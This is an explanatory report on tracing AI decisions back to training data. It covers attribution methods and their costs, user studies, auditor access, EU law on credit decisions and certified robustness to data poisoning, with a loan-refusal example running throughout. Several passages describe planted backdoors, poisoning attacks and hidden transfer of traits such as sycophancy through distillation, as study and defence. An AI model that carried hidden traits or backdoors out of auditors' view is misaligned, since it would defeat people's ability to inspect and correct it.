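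The average change in loss was −6.05 × 10⁻⁴, and the decomposition reproduced it with an average error of 4.46 × 10⁻⁸, less than one part in ten thousand. The calculation took about 15 minutes on one Nvidia H100 processor. The paper does not make clear whether that is the time for each checkpoint or for all 37, but the total would be about nine hours at most.

In the first part of training, most of the improvement came through the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. After about step 60,000, the attention layers contributed more.

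This is good evidence that the exact sum can be computed accurately for single updates to a model of this size, but the study did not trace any decision to the original training events. The 37 updates were not part of EuroLLM's actual training, which included thousands of other updates between one checkpoint and the next. A similar study of a lender's network would show how the network would have responded to typical loans at 37 points in training, but it could not identify the past loans that led to a particular refusal. Eichin and colleagues also left out the correction for momentum's later effects, although they measured the momentum already stored at each checkpoint and found that its influence kept changing sign.

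### The largest runs on language models

Several newer libraries include the EK-FAC approach from Anthropic's 2023 influence-function study. The study also looked at keyword matching as a way to shortlist training texts before calculating their influence. Shortlisting saves a lot of computing, but a text that shares no distinctive words with the query may never get a score.

Since then, better software has made larger runs practical. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library from the research group EleutherAI that stores gradients on disk and runs across several machines. The library includes the first open-source version of MAGIC. Liu and colleagues report that their library processes data 3.2 times as fast, on average, as the fastest competitor. They used it to run gradient similarity, K-FAC and EK-FAC on a model with 110 billion parameters, using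 four H200 processors.

However, each run at that size covered only 512 sequences of 512 tokens, and EuroLLM's training data is about 15 million times larger. The 110-billion-parameter run also tested only speed, not whether the scores were right.

Liu and colleagues checked accuracy on models with up to seven billion parameters. They trained each model further on 512 short sequences, in only 16 updates, and replayed this training 50 times, leaving out a different sequence each time. On GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, the AdamW version of unrolling had a rank correlation of 0.845 with the replays, slightly above MAGIC's 0.833. These are good results, but errors have little time to accumulate over 16 updates.

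Repeated retraining quickly takes too much computation as models get larger and runs get longer. As a partial substitute, Deng and colleagues offer a formula that uses only the original run to predict the error in an unrolling estimate for each example. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual size of the error. An auditor could use the formula to decide which influence scores to distrust, though it doesn't correct them.

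Researchers also disagree about how to test attribution for language models. Some compare attribution scores with the results of retraining, while others check whether a method ranks known supporting texts first. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), the two kinds of test give conflicting results, and nobody can identify the cause because the tests also use different data, queries and tasks. A method that is good at finding a document containing a fact may therefore be bad at predicting how the model would behave if it were trained without that document.

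### Recording gradients during training

Most methods recompute the training gradients after training. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) describes software that saves them during training instead. At each update, the software compresses and stores every example's gradient and collects the statistics that K-FAC needs.

Nautiyal tested it on LoRA fine-tuning, in which developers keep the original parameters fixed and train small added matrices. On a model with one billion parameters, recording added 2.6% to the training time, compared with 10.7% for the best configuration of an existing tool. On a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the figures were 11.3% and 27.0%. The two models used different numerical precision, so size alone may not explain the increase, and Nautiyal says the cause is still unknown.

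If a lender stored 64 numbers for each of 34 modules, as in the smaller test, the records for ten million past loans would take up about 87 gigabytes, which is easily affordable. But the lender has to start recording before training begins, so the method doesn't work for an existing model.

The evidence for the quality of the scores is weaker. Nautiyal could retrain only a very small transformer hundreds of times, and on it Traceprop's LDS was 0.641 and the existing tool's was 0.639. On a model with 160 million parameters, chance variation was too large for him to distinguish the methods. When he planted backdoors and wrong labels in the training data, he found them no better with attribution than with simpler measures such as the size of each example's gradient. So recording takes few resources, but a lender might not be able to use the records to find a mislabelled loan.

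| Test | Largest model | Training data covered | Reported cost or hardware | Check on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eichin and colleagues | 1.7 billion parameters | 37 simulated updates | About 15 minutes on one H100 | Scores add up to the change in loss |
| Liu and colleagues, speed | 110 billion | 512 sequences of 512 tokens | Four H200s | None at this size |
| Liu and colleagues, accuracy | 7 billion | 512 sequences of 128 tokens | One B200 | 50 replays, each without one sequence |
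| Nautiyal | 6.9 billion | A short LoRA fine-tune | 11.3% more training time | None at this size |

None of these tests traced an answer through a large model's entire training and then checked the result by retraining.

### When a model produced the training data

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded kind more likely. Each generated answer, called a rollout, is a training example. An exact account of the actual run is still possible if the developers saved the rollouts, but the effect of removing one is harder to define. Without an early rollout, the model would have been slightly different and written different answers later. Replaying the saved rollouts would miss that effect, while generating new ones would add more randomness.

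A similar problem can affect a lender that doesn't use reinforcement learning, because it has repayment records only for people an earlier model approved. If one old loan had been missing, that earlier model might have approved different people, and the current network would have trained on different records.

Researchers have only recently begun to study attribution for this stage of training. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) calls the lack of such research a "critical gap" and estimates each rollout's influence before the update, to filter out answers with faulty reasoning. *RL-IF* (2026) aims to track influence beyond the immediate update. In its experiment with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters, the model generates 64 texts, which are used for 32 updates before it generates more. Each text can therefore affect the model directly through several updates and indirectly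 through everything the model writes afterwards.

In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour with a known cause in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and tested whether attribution could find the training steps responsible. Ranking the steps by gradient size alone did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance and, in two of three runs, matched or beat the best method that took the behaviour into account. But gradient size does not depend on the decision being audited, so an auditor using it would blame the same steps every time. A more specific signal did appear in all three runs: the gradients of the words that triggered the behaviour aligned with those from places where the behaviour occurred.

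Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, can hide the source of a behaviour even when the training record is complete. *Imprinting* (2026) argues that it can change a student's behaviour in ways the task doesn't call for. Its experiment starts with 16,364 science and mathematics questions and trains students on correct answers from three teachers. One teacher tends to accept harmful requests, one tends to avoid them, and one is unmodified. The training data contains no harmful requests or refusals. If a student still picked up its teacher's tendency, a perfect trace would lead only to correct science and mathematics answers. Explaining the behaviour would also require tracing it through the teacher's own training.

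The same problem arises when one model writes synthetic training data for another. The auditor would have to trace thousands of generated texts separately, and the records might belong to another company. The auditor may not know which model wrote the data. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) tries to identify that model by comparing different models' outputs, but acknowledges that successive versions of a model may be too similar to tell apart.

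### What an outside auditor can compute

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three main kinds of access. Black-box access lets an auditor submit inputs and see the outputs. White-box access includes the parameters and gradients, and allows fine-tuning. Outside-the-box access covers information about development, such as the training data, code and documentation. Tracing a decision to training usually requires all three, but the paper found that external audits of leading models had mostly relied on black-box access.

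| What the auditor has | What the auditor can compute |
|---|---|
| Queries only | How the decision changes when the application changes |
| The finished model's parameters | Circuits, and the similarity between the applicant's gradient and those of any records the auditor supplies |
| The parameters and the training data | Influence functions and other estimates based on the finished model |
| The data, code, and parameters and optimiser state at every step | The exact sum, and estimates that follow the actual run |
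| All of these and enough computing power | Removal effects by retraining |

An auditor who has only the model's parameters can measure how training on a past loan now would change the model, but not whether the loan was in the training data. Without the training data, the auditor has no training examples to score. An auditor who can only query the model and has a few suspected records can try membership inference, which estimates whether a record was in the training data but not how it affected the model.

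In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what is possible with the full training data but without the trained model. They trained a substitute model on the same data, computed TRAK scores from it, and compared these with 50 retrained versions of the target model. They also tried training the substitute to imitate the target's outputs, which an auditor with query access could do.

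| Target | Substitute | Size relative to target | LDS | LDS after imitating the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | Same architecture | 1 | 0.324 | 0.332 |
| ResNet-9 | Much smaller ResNet | 0.015 | 0.212 | 0.208 |
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-18 | 2.3 | 0.099 | 0.105 |
| ResNet-9 | Logistic regression | 0.001 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| GPT-2 | Same architecture | 1 | 0.169 | 0.167 |
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.165 | 0.168 |
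| GPT-2 | Very small GPT-2 | 0.03 | 0.104 | 0.100 |

A substitute with a similar architecture worked fairly well compared with the full-access baseline, even when it was much smaller. Using query access to train the substitute to imitate the target added almost nothing. It made their outputs more alike, but two models can give similar answers and still have very different gradients. An auditor who knows only a lender's decisions would therefore have little basis for a trace, even with a copy of every past loan.

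The LDS values are also low in absolute terms, especially for GPT-2, where an identical architecture reached only 0.169. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues computed attribution scores from GPT-2 before it had trained on the relevant data and got an LDS of 0.182, slightly higher than the 0.161 from the fine-tuned model. This is useful for choosing training data with less computation, but it is a bad sign for an audit of one decision. If a model that has never trained on the lender's loans gives equally good scores, the scores probably reflect general similarities between records more than what happened in the lender's own training run. The LDS can't show whether this is the case because it concerns the average run.

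Developers often refuse deeper access because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers let auditors run any analysis on their system but not copy the parameters, or have them work in a secure facility. Under either arrangement, auditors could in principle compute an exact sum, provided that the developer had saved a record of the training run and could show that it was genuine.

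## Whether the results help affected people and investigators

When an auditor correctly traces a loan refusal using a genuine training record, the trace is much more useful to some of the people involved than to others. The applicant wants to know why the lender declined her and how to contest the decision. An investigator wants to find the source of a fault, and a developer wants to know what to change before the next training run.

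| The trace identifies | Refused applicant | Investigator | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential past loans | Cases to compare with her own, if she may see them | Files to check for errors | Records to correct |
| Modules | Almost nothing she can use | The place where a hidden behaviour sits | A part of the network to edit or test |
| Training stages | The company whose data counted against her | The dataset or supplier to examine first | The stage to repeat |

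*Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* is one of the few studies in which researchers asked potential users what they need. They interviewed ten people who work with machine learning in fields such as health and human resources, none of whom had heard of data attribution. Developers saw training data as their main way to improve a model, while people who only used a system were generally not interested in the data.

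The researchers then asked 31 developers to diagnose errors in a bird classifier and a credit-scoring app, using a mock-up tool that showed between one and ten influential examples. The developers chose all ten about 64% of the time and never chose just one. They disagreed about whether the tool should look for examples to remove, relabel or emphasise. The researchers counted 14 answers about changing labels, 11 about removing examples and 26 about missing training data, which a list of existing examples can't directly show.

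The participants came partly through the researchers' own contacts, and none took part as somebody whom a system had refused.

### What people learn from training examples

In the largest experiment, described in *EUCA (2021)*, Cai and colleagues tested explanations on 1,150 people in an online game in which a computer guesses what a player has drawn. Players who saw similar drawings felt that they understood the system better and thought it more capable. This is encouraging, but people can feel that they understand a system without being able to predict what it will do.

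Khadivpour and colleagues directly tested how well 300 people recruited online could predict an image classifier's choices. Each participant saw two kinds of explanation for the same pictures. After five practice pictures, they guessed which of five classes the classifier had chosen for each of five more.

| Explanation | Correct guesses | Correct guesses by those who preferred it | Times chosen as easier to understand |
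|---|---|---|---|
| Most responsible training example | 62.6% | 83.6% | 59 |
| Most similar training image from the predicted class | 64.8% | 81.5% | 50 |
| Example chosen by influence functions | 50.2% | 42.7% | 46 |
| Three methods that highlight parts of the picture | 54.8–56.2% | 47.5–53.3% | 36–59 |

The classifier was right about half of the pictures, so someone who ignored the explanations and named what she saw would have scored about 50%. Influence functions did no better. The most responsible example helped, but so did a simple search for a similar image, which used no training history. Khadivpour and colleagues suspect that the similar image revealed the predicted class without teaching people how the model behaves. The same could be true of their own method, whose examples usually revealed the class too. Everyone saw two explanations at once, so it is also hard to tell which one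 a participant relied on.

Influence functions may have done badly because of the examples they select. *RelatIF (2020)* reports that their top examples tend to be atypical or misclassified, and otherwise unrelated to the case. It proposes a relative score that favours examples more specific to the case, but leaves a large user study to others. *Natural Example-Based Explainability (2023)* reports that influential examples are more relevant to the model than examples similar to the case, but harder to interpret.

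This puts the applicant's needs in conflict with the investigator's. If the top example is a mislabelled loan to a shipping company, the applicant will probably find it an absurd explanation for her own refusal, but an investigator would be glad to have found the error.

Explanations can also change how fair a decision seems. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI (2022)*, a survey of user studies, cites an experiment in which people gave some of their lowest fairness ratings to explanations based on similar cases when those explanations exposed a model's bias. This is arguably a success, because people noticed the bias. Another study in the survey found that people rated a system as fairer after reading that its training data was balanced. So a lender could win an applicant's trust with a general statement about its data, even if it had refused her because of a faulty record.

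Small errors may make an explanation useless. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter? (2026)*, people practised predicting an AI's decisions over 20 trials with feedback, then made 20 predictions without it. Each group saw explanations that were 55%, 70%, 85% or 100% correct. Only the group with fully correct explanations predicted the decisions better than chance. The study concerns explanations in general rather than training examples, and a share of correct explanations isn't comparable with a rank correlation from retraining. Still, the result gives little reason to hope that people can make good use of a roughly accurate trace.

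None of these experiments tested whether training examples help someone to contest a real decision.

### Finding faulty and harmful data

An investigator can tolerate an unintuitive list as long as it contains the faulty records. The earlier evidence on whether it does is mixed. Garima and colleagues used influence scores to find most of the wrong labels they had planted, but Nautiyal did no better with attribution than with the size of each example's gradient.

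In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared attribution with simpler methods on several practical tasks. In one, they hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless chat examples and tested how highly each method ranked the unsafe ones. They then made the task harder by adding safe examples that resemble unsafe ones, such as polite refusals of harmful requests. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and below 0.01 for a random one.

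| Method | Unsafe examples among ordinary chat | With safe look-alikes added |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| Similarity of internal values, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS, a gradient-similarity method, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| LESS, Pythia 1B | 0.704 | 0.515 |
| EK-FAC influence functions, Pythia 1B | 0.571 | 0.313 |

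The look-alikes hardly affected the classifiers, which simply read the text. The attribution methods often flagged refusals as harmful answers, apparently because the two are similar in style. A developer who deleted everything these methods flagged would have removed some of the examples that teach a model to be safe. The rankings were still useful. When Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest and retrained the model, it became safer.

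Investigators can also use a classifier only if one exists for the fault in question. Developers have built several for toxic text, but there is no ready-made classifier that recognises loans from a branch where an analyst used the wrong definition of default. Attribution is more attractive when the investigator doesn't know what kind of fault to look for.

Attribution also did better at finding the source of a fact. Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the supporting texts with wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that matching words would no longer reveal the source. On Pythia 1B, the 50 texts ranked highest by LESS, an attribution method, included half of the supporting texts. Comparing the model's internal values found 38%, and a keyword search found 31%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best attribution method and the comparison of internal values both found about 63%, so the advantage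 may not last as models grow.

Developers got less help with choosing data. Jiao and colleagues used gradient similarity to select fine-tuning examples for an eight-billion-parameter model. This method scored slightly below random selection on all three target tests and needed 11 times as much computation.

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue that attribution should be judged by whether it improves such decisions. They want developers to use attribution to form a hypothesis about which property makes some data useful or harmful, and then test it on new data. Developers shouldn't just train more on whatever was most influential before, because the model may already have learned all it can from that data. Attribution should then be compared with methods that need less computation, with the same total compute for each, including the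 compute used for attribution. Matlin and colleagues accept that their position fails if attribution doesn't do better.

Their main example is a 2025 study by Coalson and others, who traced the toxicity of a small language model to its training documents. Removing the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of them reduced it by 33%, but the model became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores mixed toxic passages with common function words and isolated odd tokens in harmless text. When the researchers penalised only the dense clusters of high-scoring tokens during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10, and fluency stayed within the limits they had set. Matlin and colleagues point out that nobody has yet checked whether a token classifier that needs little compute would have done as well.

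The example suggests that an investigator should treat a list of influential records as a starting point. Forty influential loans from one branch might share a labelling mistake, an unusual product or a local recession, each of which calls for a different remedy. Matlin and colleagues stress that a data change can work even when the explanation behind it is wrong, so a successful repair wouldn't show that the investigator had found the right cause.

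Judging a tracing method by whether it helps plan the next model suits developers better than applicants. A method that fails this test could still correctly identify the loans in the training data that led the current model to refuse one applicant.

### When the influential examples look harmless

Reading the influential training examples helps only if they show the reason for the decision. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered, the reason isn't visible in the examples. A student model trained on its teacher's output acquired a trait of the teacher, such as a particular preference, even when that output consisted of number sequences and the researchers had removed every explicit reference to the trait. This happened only when the two models started from the same parameters.

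*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) examines when an auditor could detect subliminal learning. Its simplest case uses a network that reads handwritten digits and has a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns the digits in the normal way, and its training ignores the extra outputs. The student is trained only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, yet afterwards it reads digits well above chance. Even a perfect trace from the student's recognition of a 7 back to its training data would therefore lead to images of noise.

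The one-step formula explains why. Let Δθ be the movement of the teacher's parameters during its training, and let J be the table of gradients of the extra outputs. The teacher's extra outputs differ from the untrained student's by roughly JΔθ. With a squared-error loss, the student's first update therefore points in the direction

$$d_0 \approx J^\top J \, \Delta\theta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta\theta \cdot d_0 \approx \lVert J \, \Delta\theta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

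The square, averaged over the noise images, can't be negative, so the update moves the student toward the teacher, or at worst at right angles to that direction, whatever the images show. The trait comes from the relationship between the teacher's outputs and the shared starting parameters, so inspecting the images would not reveal it.

In this setting, an auditor doesn't need to read the data. Before the student trains, Madl measures the angle between its first update and Δθ. Across many small networks, the cosine of that angle had a rank correlation of about 0.95 with how well the student later classified digits.

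The same check doesn't work for language models that pick up a preference for a single name. Madl masked a company's name from the student's training loss, so the student never trained directly on it. The student's probability of producing the name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times the original value. The preference passed through other words whose entries in the output layer resemble the name's entry, which can happen even when the teacher and student don't share starting parameters. When Madl edited the name's entry to remove its overlap with those similar entries, the effect almost disappeared, while random edits of the same size didn't have this result. In this case, an investigator would learn more from examining the output layer than from examining the training examples.

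Four kinds of audit all missed a third trait, sycophancy, in two families of models. Madl trained student models on the outputs of a teacher model that tends to agree with users' false statements, and masked the words that signal agreement or correction. The students still acquired about 63% of the teacher's tendency, mostly through the inner layers. Madl concludes that developers have to control which teachers they use and how they collect the data, and warns that an audit designed for one kind of transfer can give false assurance about another.

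He planted these traits deliberately and did not test attribution methods, so those methods may well rank the right examples first. But the right examples look innocent. Suppose a lender trains a small network to imitate the scores of a larger one that is biased against seasonal workers. An investigator who reads the most influential files might find nothing wrong with them. A note in the development log that the scores came from the larger network would help more.

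### What the law asks for

In the European Union, an applicant's rights come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that Article 22(1) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where an exception applies, the person can usually still ask for human review and contest the decision. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself a decision covered by Article 22(1) if a lender "draws strongly" on the score.

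Article 15(1)(h) gives the applicant a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a case in which an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company must describe the "procedure and principles" so that people can understand which of their personal data it used, as MLex reported in *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

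An exact sum over training events would be a poor answer to such a request. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2025), neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much different personal data would have changed the result. A lender can work that out without any record of training, by changing the entries on the customer's form and rerunning the finished model.

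Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk systems. The affected person can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk.

It is less clear when a refused applicant can rely on Article 86. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus regulation. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) notes that the Act's general starting date remained 2 August 2026 and that only individual obligations and certain categories of system were postponed. Article 86 is separate from the main obligations for high-risk systems, which suggests that it already applies. But it depends on the high-risk category, and Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026)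 says the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027. A lender could argue that the right has no practical effect until then, and a court may have to decide.

None of these three articles requires an account of how training led to a particular decision. Guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, comes a little closer. *What goes into an explanation?* recommends explaining the data behind a decision as well as the reasons for it. For an individual decision, however, "data" means the information about the affected person that went into the system. For the training data, the guidance recommends a general account of where it came from, who chose it and how they checked its quality. A log of the developers' decisions would supply most of that account.

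A trace could still matter as evidence. If an applicant claims that wrongly labelled loans in the training data caused her refusal, investigators can test that claim by retraining the model with corrected labels, but not by changing the entries on her form.

### Other people's records

*Wrapper Boxes* proposes letting people contest decisions using the training data responsible for them, but acknowledges that decisions can't be explained this way if the data is private, as past borrowers' records usually are.

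Removing names may not protect past borrowers much, because influence functions tend to select atypical cases. A past borrower with an unusual job in a small town would be easy to recognise from her income and the date of her loan. Even if the lender withholds such details, telling the applicant that a certain person's record was influential reveals that this person once borrowed from the lender.

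Companies also have interests to protect, since a list of influential records could reveal where a lender buys its data. In C-203/22, the Court of Justice ruled that a company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret must take the matter to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests. The same procedure covers other people's personal data. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes the possibility of examining the protected information in private.

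This arrangement suits a trace fairly well. An investigator could inspect the forty original files and give the applicant a finding, such as "the branch recorded late payments as defaults", without showing her any of them. She would get a reason she can use, but she would have to trust the investigator's reading of the evidence.

The alternatives the lender could publish itself are weaker. Totals for each class, which Pfahler and Morik suggested, protect individual borrowers but give the applicant little information, because it would be true of almost every refusal that past defaulters raised the score and reliable borrowers lowered it. A short selection of harmless-looking examples would be more vivid but could mislead her, and *Wrapper Boxes* acknowledges that showing fewer examples than the model used makes an explanation less faithful. If the lender also chooses which examples to leave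 out, the applicant cannot know whether it did so to protect privacy.

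## What certification would require

A refused applicant who receives an explanation has to trust the lender or investigator who wrote it. A certificate is supposed to reduce the need for trust, so it has to meet conditions that an explanation doesn't have to meet. It needs a precise claim, a threshold for passing, and a limit on the error. It also needs evidence that a sceptical outsider can check, and a way to tell whether the claim still holds after the lender updates the model.

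### From an explanation to a claim

Nobody could certify the claim "Loans from the northern branch strongly influenced this refusal", though it may be a good explanation, because it is unclear what would make it false. A certifiable version would be "If this training run is repeated with corrected labels on the forty northern loans, the applicant's estimated risk stays above the 22% cut-off." The circuit certificates of He and colleagues take this form, though their claims concern success rates over many prompts.

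| Requirement | Exact sum over training events | Estimated removal effect | Retraining without the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise claim | Yes, about one run | Yes, once the auditor fixes the data and the run | Yes |
| Threshold | None | The lender's cut-off | The lender's cut-off |
| Limit on error | For the total, but not for each entry | Rarely | Yes, if the run repeats exactly |
| Evidence for a sceptic | The saved run, if genuine | Comparison with some retrained models | Data, code and enough computing power |
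| After an update | Old entries stay valid and new ones extend the sum | Needs a new estimate | Needs a new run |

The exact sum handles updates well, since each entry describes something that has already happened. Its weakness is that there is no threshold at which the size of a contribution makes a refusal improper.

Estimated removal effects have an obvious threshold but usually no proven error bound, and a high rank correlation with retraining can't substitute for such a bound. The AA-Score has a proven error bound, but that bound is of little use for long training runs.

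Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, use "certification" more narrowly, for checks where the checker has to rely on a proof from the developer, and call a check "auditing" if the checker has access to the training data. By these definitions, most methods for tracing decisions could only support an audit.

### A guarantee for one decision

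A guarantee about training data already exists for single decisions, but it requires a different way of training. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced the method. A lender using it would divide its past loans into, say, 50 non-overlapping groups, train a separate network on each, and let the networks vote on each applicant. A fixed formula assigns each loan to a group using only that loan's own record, so adding or removing one loan never moves another to a different group. The software also sorts the records and fixes the random seeds. Adding or removing a loan therefore changes only one network and at most one vote.

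Suppose 31 networks vote to decline an applicant and 19 vote to approve her. In the worst case, each loan added or removed switches one vote from decline to approve. Five changes would leave the vote at 26 to 24, so the lender would still decline her. Six would produce a tie, and the lender would still decline her only if its rule is to decline on ties. Seven could reverse the decision.

In general, the number of changes that a decision is certain to withstand is

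$$\bar\rho(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}_{c' < c}\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where n_c is the number of votes for the winning class c and the brackets mean rounding down. The last term adds one vote to any rival class that would win a tie.

Editing a record counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the new version may belong to a different group. The 31–19 vote therefore certifies the refusal against only two edited records, or three if ties favour refusal. If only the labels can be wrong, the lender can assign loans to groups without using the labels, so each wrong label counts as one change. The vote then certifies the refusal against five wrong labels, or six if ties favour refusal.

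The guarantee holds for every possible choice of five loans, so nobody has to test the roughly 8 × 10³² ways to remove five loans from ten million past loans. It also covers redundancy among up to five loans, because it holds even if they are nearly identical.

The forty northern loans are a harder case because, if the formula spreads loans evenly, they would affect about 28 of the 50 networks, far more than the guarantee allows. The lender could instead put all the loans from each branch in the same group. Then the forty loans would affect only one network, and the 31–19 vote would withstand any errors in the records of any five branches, provided the branch names were right. But each network would be trained on loans from only a few branches and might be inaccurate for other branches' customers.

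This kind of training also makes removal effects easier to calculate exactly. To find out what would have happened without a particular loan, the lender retrains one small network and recounts the votes.

### Accuracy and cost

Levine and Feizi tested the method on three sets of images. The guarantee in the table is the number of changes that can be made with the vote remaining correct for at least half of the test images. The times are for training all the networks one after another on a single processor.

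| Images and type of change | Networks | Accuracy | Guarantee | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, additions or removals | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| Handwritten digits, additions or removals | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| Traffic signs, additions or removals | 50 | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10, additions or removals | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10, additions or removals | 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
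| CIFAR-10, wrong labels only | 50 | 90.9% | 25 | 0.8 hours |
| CIFAR-10, wrong labels only | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 | 5.5 hours |

More networks make a larger guarantee possible, but each network then has less data to learn from. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 networks to 250 reduced both the accuracy and the guarantee. The results for wrong labels are much better because all the networks share features learned from the whole set of unlabelled images, which the method assumes nobody has tampered with. (The training times for wrong labels leave out that shared step.)

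Nine changes among 50,000 images is a very small number. A lender worried about one careless analyst would need to cover hundreds of records.

The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes one wrong label is enough to change a network's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many wrong labels each network can withstand. If every network that voted to decline needed at least four wrong labels to change its vote, the 31–19 decision would withstand 23 wrong labels instead of five. On CIFAR-10, ten networks assessed this way had a median guarantee up to 26.5% larger than that of 1,000 networks assessed the old way. However, these networks were idealised and infinitely wide.

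A much better general method may not exist. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that if its conjecture is true, this kind of voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee, as long as the individual networks learn from as little data as possible. That constant factor could still be large in practice.

Researchers have begun to extend the approach to text. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes its guarantees as conservative. It also tests a vote among 20 models against a real attack that manipulated 10% of the data on human preferences. In one test on a model with a billion parameters, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.5% of the time against the vote. This result is encouraging, but resisting one known attack does not guarantee resistance to others.

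### Bounds on ordinary training

Most lenders would rather keep their single network. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) show how to calculate a guarantee without changing ordinary training. At each update, their method calculates lower and upper limits on the values each parameter could have reached if someone had altered up to a set number of training examples. After training, it calculates the lowest and highest scores that parameters within these limits could give the applicant. If both scores are on the same side of the cut-off, no such alteration could have changed the decision.

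Suppose the label on A in the two-example model could be anything from 1.5 to 2. After the update on A, w is between 1.05 and 1.075 and v is between 0.6 and 0.65. After the update on B, the limits are 0.868 to 0.924 for w and 0.300 to 0.385 for v, so the output for the query must be between 0.260 and 0.356.

The calculated range proves that the uncertain label doesn't affect the decision if the lender declines everyone with an output above 0.2, but not if the cut-off is 0.3. Yet training with every possible label on A would give outputs only between 0.301 and 0.312, so the lender would decline the applicant in every case, even at 0.3. The calculated range is about nine times too wide after just two updates because the method treats the parameters as if they could vary independently. In the real run, a higher label on A raises both parameters, and the update on B then pushes them down harder.

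This problem gets worse with deeper networks and longer training. Sosnin and colleagues note that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual, and that the limits are especially loose when there are many classes. The method also counts altered examples per batch instead of over the whole dataset, but it typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. On handwritten digits with wrong labels, it never gave a better guarantee than voting, but voting needed 3,000 networks.

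The bounds are more useful for a short final stage of training. Sosnin and colleagues took a network that separates normal from abnormal eye scans and fine-tuned its last layer on a disease that was not in its original training data. With fewer than about 600 wrong labels in each batch of 6,000 scans, the fine-tuned network was certain to be more accurate than the original. A lender that adapts an existing network to a new product could perhaps get a similar guarantee.

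Later work certifies a wider range of claims. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) applies the same kind of limit to the deletion of records and to privacy. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, allow for an attacker who alters both the training data and the new input, as a backdoor requires. Their method averages over models trained on random samples of the data with random noise added, which limits how much a small alteration can change the average. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) claims to offer the first general method for ordinary training that certifies every true claim and no false ones. Exact methods tend to need a lot of computation, though. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, an earlier one for neural networks was practical only for a few hundred training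 examples.

### A stable decision can still be wrong

All these guarantees concern stability, meaning the decision would stay the same after a limited change to the data. They don't show that the decision is fair or correct.

Suppose the lender's staff undervalued seasonal workers at every branch for years. Each of the 50 groups would then contain the same bias, and all 50 networks might vote to decline a seasonal worker. Her refusal would withstand at least 24 changes, nearly the maximum. A fair decision about a borderline applicant might have a majority of 26 votes to 24 and withstand only one change, or none. A set of networks that declined everybody would also get the strongest possible guarantee.

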